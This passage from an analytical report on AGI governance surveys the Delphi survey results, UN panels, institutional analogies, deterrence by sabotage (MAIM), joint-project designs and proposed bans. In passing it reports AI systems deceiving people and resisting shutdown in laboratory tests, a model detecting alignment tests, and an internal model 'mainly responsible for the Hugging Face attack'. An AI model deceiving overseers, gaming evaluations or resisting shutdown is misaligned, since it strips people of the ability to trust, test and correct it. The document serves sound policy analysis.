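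In the second phase, the Millennium Project turned those answers into possible rules and institutions and asked a larger group to rate them. *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports the results. The project used a Real-Time Delphi. In a traditional Delphi survey, organisers send experts a questionnaire, summarise the answers without names, and send the summary back with the next questionnaire, so that participants can reconsider their views without being swayed by who made each argument. The real-time version replaces these rounds with one online questionnaire. From 15 November to 31 December 2023, participants could return as often as they liked to read other people's comments and revise their own answers.

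They gave each of 41 possible requirements a score out of 10. Many of the requirements are written for two layers of regulation, in which a government licenses AGI systems and a UN agency certifies the government's licensing procedure. Before certification, a developer would have to prove in an audit that its system was safe. Afterwards, software inside the AGI would continuously report to the authorities, and users would keep a log, like an aircraft's flight recorder, that investigators could use to reconstruct a decision.

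Participants mostly favored rules about how an AGI should behave. Three-quarters gave a 9 or 10 to the rule that an AGI must not be able to disable a human-controlled off-switch, and 74% to the rule that it must identify itself as AI. Fewer gave a 9 or 10 to intrusive ways of enforcing such rules: 47% for unscheduled inspections, 40% for random access to code by the UN agency, 38% for the power to intercept the chips and electricity of serious repeat offenders, and 29% for continuous auditing by built-in software.

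In their comments, participants questioned even the popular items. One warned that an off-switch could do damage if someone pressed it by mistake or used it as a weapon, and another that shutting down an AGI in a health service could kill people. Sixty per cent gave a 9 or 10 to "Asimov's three laws of robotics", which come from science fiction, though another participant pointed out that Asimov repeatedly wrote about how badly the laws worked.

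Participants also rated five models of global governance for effectiveness:

| Model | High or very high | Low or very low | People who rated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-stakeholder body assisted by narrow AI | 51% | 19% | 179 |
| UN AGI agency working with existing UN and trade bodies | 47% | 25% | 184 |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 25% | 187 |
| Most powerful chips in internationally supervised centres | 42% | 36% | 180 |
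| UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 26% | 190 |

The top-rated model is a body in which governments, companies, academics and non-governmental organisations make decisions together. Narrow AI programs would each carry out one requirement, such as checking a log, and report to the people in charge. This would help with the volume of work, but one participant doubted that a narrow program could tell whether an AGI had broken an ethical rule.

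In the second, more conventional model, a UN AGI agency would lead, and the International Telecommunication Union, the World Trade Organization and the UN Development Programme would each handle part of the work. Supporters thought states would trust this model more than the alternatives, but critics thought all these organisations were too slow.

In the decentralised model, which is barely an institution, AGI would emerge from the interactions of many developers, as on SingularityNET, a network that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel founded. Several participants said this would happen whatever anyone decided, so some of the model's 45% may reflect a forecast rather than an endorsement. Another participant objected that "no ownership means no accountability".

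Under the fourth model, a treaty would place all the most powerful chips in a limited number of computing centres and give every member state equal rights to use them. It is the only model that controls something physical, and it divided the panel most. Critics said that it would remove the profit that pays for AI, that states outside the treaty could build AGI anyway, and that the centres would be irresistible to hackers.

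The last model would start frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra in the narrow division. Officials would then have to agree on when GPT-6 Astra became AGI before the other division could act on it, a weakness to be expected given the definitions in Section 1. Participants expected the divisions to fight over jurisdiction as a result.

### What the ratings can show

The panel was self-selected from people the Millennium Project reached through its "nodes", which are local groups around the world, and its other contacts. Later summaries give the panel's size as 335 people from 65 countries, but according to the original report, 338 people signed in and only 229 answered any questions. Of those who stated their gender, 76% were men. Europeans made up 39% of the panel and Africans 3%. The listed participants include Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, along with consultants, retired officials,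 two science fiction writers and Glenn himself.

A group like this is good at finding options and objections, and the comments are the most useful part of the report. The percentages are much weaker evidence. Even if the raters had been a random sample, each figure would have a margin of error of about seven points either way, which is most of the gap between the first model and the last. The leading model's 51% comes from adding rounded figures, and the actual count was 90 people out of 179. Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* described this hybrid of people and AI as the system "rated the most likely" to work, which is accurate about the ranking but makes a near-even split sound more conclusive than it is.

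The results are also limited by the questions, which defined AGI as a system that can edit its own code, and by the 41 requirements, which covered only non-military systems. One participant expected AGI to come first from unregulated military research, in which case the licensing system would not cover it. Even a well-sampled survey of opinion cannot show that an untried institution would be effective.

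In the third phase, Goertzel, Glenn and three others each wrote a scenario of AGI governance up to 2035, ranging from failure to success. The Millennium Project (2026) published all three phases together in August. Such scenarios can show how an institution might fail, but not how likely that is.

### The report to the former presidents

The study led the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA) to invite Glenn. The Council consists of former presidents of the Assembly and is not a decision-making organ of the UN. In his blog post *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025), David Wood, another of the scenario writers, likens it to Britain's House of Lords, though the Lords, unlike the Council, can delay laws. At a meeting in Seoul in 2024, the Council called for a panel of AGI experts. Glenn chaired the panel, and its other members included Russell, Yoshua Bengio and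 Lan Xue, all serving in a personal capacity.

The panel's report came out in May 2025, and The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) says that the panel formally submitted it to the Assembly's president. No member state had voted on the report, but some news outlets overstated its authority by attributing it to the UN. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* said that "the United Nations has warned" about AGI, and Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* also described a cautionary statement by the UN.

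The panel urges haste, arguing that AGI could arrive before the end of the decade while institutions take years to build. It wants the General Assembly to hold a special session solely on AGI, which under the UN Charter requires a request from the Security Council or a majority of member states. In his May 2026 slides, Glenn still listed such a request among the next steps. Even if the session took place, the Assembly could only make recommendations, because its resolutions on such matters do not bind states.

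### The four proposals

The observatory would track research and development relevant to AGI and give member states early warning. *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)*, the Dutch edition of the UNCPGA report, says the observatory should draw on the UN's scientific panel on AI and on UNESCO's method for assessing how ready countries are for AI. Glenn's slides also point to capability indicators that the OECD announced in June 2025. These are useful, but none would reveal what a company is doing with a model it has not released. The report gives the observatory no right to demand that information, and an observatory that relied on goodwill would probably learn less than METR did at Anthropic.

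Certification has the largest technical problem of the proposals. *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (Glenn, 2025) describes an international system that would identify best practices and certify the security, development and use of AGI, including its "alignment with human values, controlled and non-deceptive behavior". Yet the UNCPGA report itself says that leading developers have no workable proposal for preventing the gravest risks with high confidence, and it cites research in which a model often recognised that it was taking an alignment test. A system that behaved well only because it detected the test would be certified. A participant in the Delphi survey more practically suggested starting with "red lines", such as self-replication or advice on biological weapons, and requiring developers to prove that their systems do not cross them. This would still be hard to prove, but inspectors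 would know which behaviours to test for.

The framework convention would set shared aims and define levels of risk, each with a proportionate international response. The response might be common standards at a low level, licensing at a higher one, and joint research facilities for the riskiest systems. The convention would also contain red lines or tripwires, for which the report cites Karnofsky's work. This is the best developed of the four ideas, since it lets states sign before they agree on details, though they might then never agree. The convention would bind only the states that ratified it, so if a state with leading developers stayed out, the tripwires would not cover the developers they matter most for.

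The proposal may also come too late. Glenn's 2025 slides call for a General Assembly session, national licensing systems and an international agency all to be in place within three years. By the calculation in the previous section, if time horizons double every four months, an institution that takes three years to set up has to be started when horizons reach about 20 minutes to be ready for month-long tasks. GPT-5's horizon was already over two hours when Glenn made the slides. If horizons double every seven months, the starting point is about 4.7 hours, and he was roughly on time.

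The panel asked only for a feasibility study of an agency, preferably a fast one. The report mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a possible model but says that governing AGI is far more complex than governing nuclear energy. The panel did not choose among the Delphi survey's models or say what an agency should be able to forbid. Its caution is understandable, and the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) was similarly cautious. An agency would also need reliable funding, and Secretary-General António Guterres complained in a July 2026 briefing, transcribed by the United Nations, that member states do not always pay their contributions in full or on time.

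### What nuclear, aviation and climate institutions could lend

Politicians and executives cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first as a model for an AGI agency. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said the world "may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate AI, according to Glenn's slides. The IAEA was founded in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the agency, and its inspectors check the declarations. The agency's board can report violations to the UN Security Council. States accept this partly because the treaty also promises them help with peaceful nuclear energy. An AGI agency could copy the IAEA's permanent technical staff, its inspectors' right of entry, and the offer of benefits in return for restraint.

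The analogy with the IAEA fails partly because AI has no exact equivalent of enriched uranium, which is scarce, hard to make and impossible to copy. Anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them in full. Chips are the closest equivalent, which is why one Delphi model would lock them up, but counting chips does not show what a model can do. Whether inspectors could learn enough from chips to check an agreement is a separate technical question. The IAEA also deals with governments, while private companies build most advanced AI. Nuclear inspection has not always worked either. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima, and few people who expect AGI this decade think there is that much time to set up a similar agency.

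Civil aviation is a closer match for the two-layer licensing in the Delphi study. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency created by the Chicago Convention of 1944, sets minimum standards. Each state certifies its own aircraft and pilots, and other members recognise the certificates if they meet the minimum. ICAO audits how well states supervise their airlines, but it cannot ground an aeroplane. Other countries can penalise an airline they do not trust by closing their airspace to it. One Delphi participant wanted this arrangement for AGI, with national rules and spot checks that the UN would coordinate.

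Certification modelled on aviation would not need a world regulator to enforce it, because each state could bar its businesses from using uncertified models, just as it can refuse landing rights to aircraft. Developers would then need certificates to reach foreign markets. But this would not restrain a model used only inside its developer's laboratory, such as OpenAI's Internal Model 1, which was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Aviation regulators also have a standard of airworthiness, developed over a century of crashes and investigations. There is no agreed equivalent for AGI, which, unlike an aircraft, could modify itself after being certified.

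Climate institutions separate the science from the politics. Since 1988 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed published research, and governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, signed in 1992, left emission targets to later agreements. The first, the Kyoto Protocol, followed in 1997 and came into force only in 2005, without the United States. The IPCC's method would be harder to apply to AGI because much of the important evidence is unpublished and belongs to companies. A reporting cycle of several years would also be much too long. The Panel the UN has since created for AI had to summarise its evidence in weeks.

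A framework convention can move faster than this. Governments signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in 1985, agreed its Montreal Protocol in 1987 and brought the protocol into force in 1989. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. Frontier AI also has few producers, which helps, but nobody has a safe substitute to sell to a company or government that wants AGI. In *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence*, an article on the Club of Rome's site, Glenn hopes that shared fear will do for AGI what it did for nuclear weapons. That fear would have to make up for the lack of a substitute, and so far it is not very evenly shared.

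### One strong body or several

The Delphi models and the 2025 report leave open how much power to centralise. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp examined this question in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), using the history of trade, environmental and arms control regimes. They argue that a single organisation has more political influence and saves states the cost of attending many overlapping meetings, a cost that is hardest on poor countries with few diplomats. A well-designed organisation can also stop "forum shopping", in which a state or company takes its case to whichever body will be most lenient.

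But a single organisation can be slow and brittle. It also has to choose between strict rules that few states will accept and weak rules that many will. Several bodies can experiment, and if one fails, the rest continue. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a good central institution for a coherent set of issues could be better than fragmentation, but that locking in a bad one could be worse. They expected fragmentation to last for now and wanted researchers to monitor whether the separate bodies began to coordinate.

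An AGI agency could be locked into the wrong design. For example, one founded in 2023 on the Millennium Project's older definition of AGI might still have no authority over Astra. If its members had to ratify every change of definition, the agency would be worse off than a loose group of national institutes, which could simply test the new model.

Fragmentation harms some functions more than others. If five bodies measure capabilities with different test harnesses and thresholds, a developer can cite whichever result it prefers, and governments cannot compare warnings. Licensing can differ between countries with less harm, as it does in aviation, if they share a common minimum. This favours a central body for measurement, with licensing left to states at first. Such a body would be a much smaller commitment than a full agency, and its mistakes would be easier to correct. However, it could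 not stop a dangerous project that the host government wanted to continue.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The structure the UN has created for AI most closely resembles the IPCC. World leaders promised a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly agreed on the terms for both in August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the Assembly adopted these terms by consensus, and that developing countries stressed full inclusion while the EU stressed scientific independence.

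The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms, according to AFP's *UN establishes expert panel to guide global governance of AI* (2025). They took up their posts in February 2026, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Their task is to assess the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. They cannot inspect companies, require data or set rules, and their mandate excludes policy recommendations.

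The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Ressa told reporters that the members had written it in about a month and a half, with data running through May. She called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 scientists had to accept everything in it. The report found that the best scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be too hard for AI, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. It also found that the United States had 75% of the computing capacity in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, and China had 15%. The more than 40 existing governance instruments were fragmented, and most were at the company level.

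The co-chairs were blunter about control than many official bodies have been. Bengio said that there were no known technical guarantees that AI would follow instructions, norms or laws, and Ressa said that systems had deceived people and resisted shutdown in laboratory tests. She added that developers' risk thresholds lacked standard evaluation or outside verification. United Nations (2026) likewise warned in its summary that current safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities.

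A reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to analyse models before release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's role. When another reporter objected that the IPCC had described the science for decades without stopping climate change, he said that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, as political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries had shown. Ressa added that the neutral approach made the report usable in both Washington and Beijing. This is a good reason for the Panel's restraint, but the value of its work then depends on others acting on it.

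AGI also remains a minor part of its work. Glenn's slides from May quote Bengio as saying that members were much more worried about present harms, inequality and concentrated power, and that some resisted discussing more hypothetical dangers. The resistance came from ordinary academics as well as members with links to industry. Bengio expected the report to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control it might lead to. This account is second-hand and predates the report's publication. In July, however, he told reporters that the widening gap between capabilities and risk management might have catastrophic outcomes, and he described AI that designs its own successors as plausible but uncertain.

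The political half of the arrangement, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 for two days. Governments take part along with companies, researchers and other groups. Ressa said that "the prescribing" would happen there, but the Assembly created the Dialogue for policy discussion and consensus-building, and any consensus would still need national laws or a treaty before it bound a developer. The agenda also includes development and digital divides, so the Dialogue must divide its time between AGI and needs that many member states find more pressing.

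Together, the two bodies do part of the job Glenn's panel wanted an observatory to do. The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, which is slow for an early warning when capabilities may double every four months. Glenn has asked it to set up a working group on AGI, and short updates from that group between the main reports would provide faster warning at little expense. The group would also need access to unreleased models. At present only the developers can grant that access, though the governments with jurisdiction over them could require it.

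## Who may build AGI: one state, a joint project or nobody

The UN bodies in Glenn's proposals would watch or certify whoever was building AGI. Other proposals first address whether one government, several governments together, or nobody may build it. They differ over who would own the finished system and how to treat states that had no share in it.

### A programme run by one state

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme. The US would control and fund it under US law, private companies would do the work, and other countries would have no say. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the Pentagon would give AI projects a "DX" rating, the top level of its priority system, which obliges suppliers to fill an order ahead of almost all others. Congress would also let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with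 the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

The Commission did not settle who would own the resulting AGI. In the original Manhattan Project, the Army controlled the main plants and the president decided whether to use the bomb. A programme that worked through contracts could leave the AGI owned by the government, or by a company with the government as its largest customer. Government ownership could make it easier for a president to seize power, which today takes the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials, because AGI could replace many of them. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, favours an international project over a US-only one partly because it would reduce the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship.

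The Genesis Mission, a large US state programme for AI, has a different purpose. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission's 278 projects, which use AI to speed up research. The government's web page *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* lists the mission under the slogan "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." The slogan may be about AI in general, although it sounds like a bid for dominance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that, by order of President Trump, "Super Intelligence" now replaces "Artificial Intelligence" in official use. An analyst in Beijing could not be sure which meaning was intended.

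### Deterrence by sabotage

Eric Schmidt chaired the commission that in 2021 urged the United States to work towards general AI. Four years later he warned against rushing to build it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would work only if rivals accepted permanent inferiority, or the risk of a global disaster, without trying to prevent it. They expect rivals to sabotage the project instead, and they want governments to build a stable system of deterrence on that threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, only the threat of sabotage by rivals would stop anyone from building superintelligence alone.

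Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence would have superhuman scientists and engineers. It could then develop new weapons faster than rivals could respond, and might even neutralise their nuclear forces. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that one state could get so far ahead, because US and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of months could become decisive once AI does all AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion". METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in 2026 is some evidence of acceleration, but doubling the pace would not turn a short lead into lasting dominance.

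If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, states could not tolerate a rival's project to build it. They would be at the rival's mercy if it succeeded, and everyone might die if it lost control. Promises of peaceful use would not help much, since Russia, for instance, would not believe the United States. This is the most convincing part of the argument. Wildeford and Delaney object that governments may lack the foresight to see the danger and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think little foresight is necessary, because intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it.

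Rivals would also have to notice the project in time, and this part of the argument is much weaker. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would find each other's progress harder to observe than MAIM assumes. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, gives several reasons in *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025). One example of a red line, from Hendrycks, is thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. But a developer could approach that line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack, and the last step might happen too quickly for anyone to respond. States could demand inspections under threat of sabotage, as *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests, but they would need information from the inspections to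 know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence in most projections, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring nuclear retaliation, and nobody has tested that limit. But a power cut is easy to notice, whereas Anthropic may have taken almost four months to notice that it had crossed its own research threshold, even with full access to its data. A foreign spy agency would probably take longer.

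An attack would then have to stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are so large and hot that they are hard to hide underground, that most laboratories have weak security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Abecassis replies that these attacks would mostly cause delay. A developer can return to a saved copy if a training run is corrupted. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he had seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other constantly and both kept going, though he admits the sample is small. One of several critics at RAND, a US research institute, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible at all, because neither country could carry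 it out without nuclear weapons.

Even a credible threat might not change anyone's mind. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND observed that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as a state whose programme is sabotaged. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 1,000, has 50 left to spend, and expects sabotage to stop the project nine times in ten. Continuing is worth

0.1 × 1,000 − 50 = 50,

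and giving up is worth nothing, so it continues. To deter it, rivals would have to raise their chance of success above 95%, or add a punishment that costs it more than about 56 each time they stop the project. Abecassis expects them to need the punishment, such as attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI, and this would make a wider war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not claim that MAIM would always prevent superintelligence. A government that feared sabotage would have to spend money on defences, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions if it refused every demand for inspection. These effects would slow a race but would not settle who may build AGI.

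Nuclear deterrence is sturdier because it depends on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable victory must be before a nuclear first strike is worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here I is the cost of the attempt, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used. If I is 1 and D is 100, then V* is about 12 when π is 0.9, but 910 when π is 0.1. A country whose weapons can survive an attack can therefore risk waiting. In the paper's model of an AGI race, however, the loser cannot retaliate, because the winner dominates it in every field. Waiting doesn't protect the loser from an accident either, since both are ruined if the winner's system escapes control.

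Hendrycks and Khoja consider comparisons with nuclear deterrence unhelpful, because under MAIM rivals would strike before the project was finished and would not need to retaliate afterwards. This is fair, but MAIM then depends on detecting the project in time, which is its weakest point. A state that was unsure might attack a harmless data centre, or wait too long and then attack in panic. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if developers protected their projects well against hacking and sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would be left. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their projects in ways that look like escalation. States would find this hard to do, because some of the same defences also keep out criminals.

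They are right that many of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns, for example, that a race would make a crisis more likely to turn into war over Taiwan, where nearly all of the most advanced AI chips are made. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States instead make itself resilient enough to withstand a rival's AGI, as Cold War powers made their nuclear forces able to survive a first strike. They think an all-out race is driven by the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. If such resilience is possible, coming second would be bearable and there would be less reason to attack. It would not help against an AGI that nobody controlled.

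### Joint projects on the model of CERN and Intelsat

A joint project would make several states owners of the same system, so none would have to fear the others' success. Most proposals borrow from an existing organisation, and the choice of organisation matters because their rules on voting, secrecy and rewards differ.

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Its members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote in the governing council. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues drew on this model to suggest an "AI Safety Project" that would give researchers enough computing power and access to advanced models to study how to make them safe. They warned that the project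 might pull safety researchers away from the companies that build those models.

CERN's rules suit safety research better than building AGI. Publishing a safety technique helps everyone, but publishing the design of an AGI would let any well-funded group copy it. CERN also cannot stop others from doing physics, so an AGI laboratory with the same rules would have to compete with OpenAI and its Chinese rivals, and it would most likely fail by falling behind them.

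Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends a commercial precedent instead. Intelsat was an organisation of states that owned and ran the first global communications satellite system. The United States could have built the system alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a network that served only rich countries. In 1964 the United States signed interim agreements with European states, Canada, Japan and Australia, only two years after Congress had authorised the scheme. A US company, COMSAT, managed the system, and other companies competed to build it. By 1969 Intelsat covered every inhabited continent.

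Votes in Intelsat depended on use, measured at first by telephone traffic, so the United States began with 60.1%. The agreements guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of votes in addition to the American ones. If a deadlock over budgets, contracts or launches lasted 60 days, the requirement dropped to 8.5%. This was exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever. Allies accepted this partly because the agreements were temporary. The permanent ones, which took effect in 1973, capped the US share at 40%.

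Forethought's 2026 note adapts these rules to AGI but cautions that many of the details are surely wrong. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip manufacturing. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10^27 operations, roughly the outside estimate of what was used to train Anthropic's Mythos.

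The shares would be as follows:

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founding members together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Not clearly settled |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% | Countries only |

The United States could take ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as which values to train into the system or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. If companies, which get no votes, bought all of the 23%, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%, enough to reach two-thirds without any ally. The founders' agreement would then be the only check on it, so a real treaty would have to restore that condition, which the draft treaty attached to the note leaves out of its voting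 clause.

Forethought adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the country. The leaders of all nine founding states would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the whole. Forethought proposes this last safeguard only "if technically feasible". That condition is necessary because chips must be able to read a model to run it, and half of the chips would be on American soil. The kill switches are a more definite check, but they might let one small member hold up the whole project to extract a concession.

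The project would reward outside countries that did not train frontier models without permission or attack members. They would get cheap but restricted access to the AI, trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of the 10% of equity. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among countries and half by population. With about 190 countries, each would get roughly 0.03% of the project from the equal half, and India would get nearly 0.9% more for its population. If AGI produced most of the world's income, even these shares would be worth a great deal, but they would give countries little influence. Countries that refused to stop unauthorized training would lose all AI-related trade with members.

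China could join, but only as a non-founding member of an organisation with an American majority. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make joining easier for China, even though Taiwan is home to the most important chip manufacturer. If China refused, the project would be in a race with China, and all the arguments about sabotage would apply to the project.

The main risk to an AGI project on this model is that its strongest member stops following the rules. In 1973 the United States accepted a smaller share of Intelsat because it had promised to renegotiate, satellite technology was spreading, and nothing vital was at stake. Forethought's draft similarly calls for permanent agreements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. By then the member with the most control over the system might have no reason to give any of it up. The scheme depends on whether anyone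 could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive advantage, which Forethought's 2025 study lists as a question for future work.

### One laboratory with a monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that only one laboratory be allowed to build advanced AI. The laboratory's authority would come from a treaty that the United States and China might lead and any state could join. Signatories would order cloud-computing companies to block training runs above 10^24 operations, about three times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. They would also track advanced chips and stop exports to countries that did not comply. The plan would not affect narrow systems, such as programs that read medical scans or detect fraud.

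MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, look for designs it could prove safe, and only then slowly make them more powerful. If it could not prove a design safe, it would stop until someone made a breakthrough. Its computers would not be connected to the internet, and its scientists would work in separate groups and undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting it in a neutral country such as Singapore. Members would share its discoveries, beginning with scientific and medical results from narrow AI. If general systems proved controllable, members would share the profits from those too.

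Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. One laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many independent ones, and they also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. Open membership conflicts with secrecy, so most states would join the moratorium without seeing the most advanced research. A limit on computing power also becomes less effective as programmers learn to achieve the same ability with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every eight months, a limit of 10^24 would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10^23 after two years to stay as effective. MAGIC's discoveries about making small models more capable would be dangerous if they leaked, because they could weaken the limit faster.

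Hausenloy and colleagues say much less about who would control the finished system. Their paper has no voting rule like Forethought's and does not specify who could order MAGIC to use its AI, or against whom. *Taking control* (2023), which Andrea Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil, promises "democratic oversight" through the same institution, but its outline also omits these rules. A monopoly would remove the race between companies and states, but whoever captured the laboratory would have no competitor to restrain them. This is MAGIC's main danger, and equal access to medical discoveries would not reduce it. The MAGIC paper also does not address whether states would ever agree to the moratorium.

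### A ban, a conditional ban or a slower pace

By June 2026 Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, was calling for a prohibition and no longer mentioned a special laboratory. In an article in Persuasion, he argues that nobody has a technique for controlling AI far more capable than humans, and that if one developer found one, another could still go ahead without it. He therefore wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international prohibition. Signatories would respond to violations with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. He thinks there is little time to do this, because better algorithms and smaller chips may soon make such projects too hard to find.

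Unlike a ban of this kind, a conditional ban has a built-in end, at least on paper. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably". Miotti cites its signatories, among them Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, as evidence of a broad coalition for prohibition. This is fair, but they endorsed a less absolute ban than the one he proposes. The Statement has no enforcement plan and does not specify who would decide whether a consensus existed.

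MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would create a coalition led by the United States and China that forbids training runs above 10^24 operations and stops research that leads towards superintelligence. The limit is a tenth of the amount at which EU law presumes systemic risk, so it would halt all new frontier training, though people could keep using existing AI. The ban would last until development could go ahead without catastrophic risk. MIRI concedes that the political will for it does not yet exist.

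*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a looser condition than MIRI's draft. Developers could train models above a compute threshold as long as they passed audits of the model, their security and their management. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risk was unacceptable. MIRI's conditional ban would keep development illegal until someone showed that it was safe, whereas this treaty would let it continue until an auditor found that it was too dangerous. When test results are ambiguous, as they usually are, the ban would in effect be permanent, while the treaty would allow development to continue.

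In September 2026, Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, called on every country to require a licence before a company develops or releases a system, to make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and to halt the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). This would ban one route to superintelligence and license the rest. That ban may be easier to define than a ban on superintelligence, a word the US government now uses for AI in general, but regulators would still have to decide when ordinary AI-assisted programming became self-improvement.

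Under a pacing approach, anyone may build AGI, but more slowly. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei set out three steps: outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. Under Amodei's plan, the companies would still own their systems and would rely on voluntary commitments to each other until governments made rules.

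Slowing AI development can allow time to set up institutions. If time horizons double every four months, they take about 13.5 months to grow from 16 hours to the 167 hours of a working month. Halving the pace would extend this to 27 months, long enough to set up an institution that takes two years. Anthropic's two-month postponement of its next training run would, at best, delay progress by about half a doubling. But pacing does not restrain a developer that refuses to take part. Companies that slow down together may also face problems under competition law, and a company that slows down alone loses customers.

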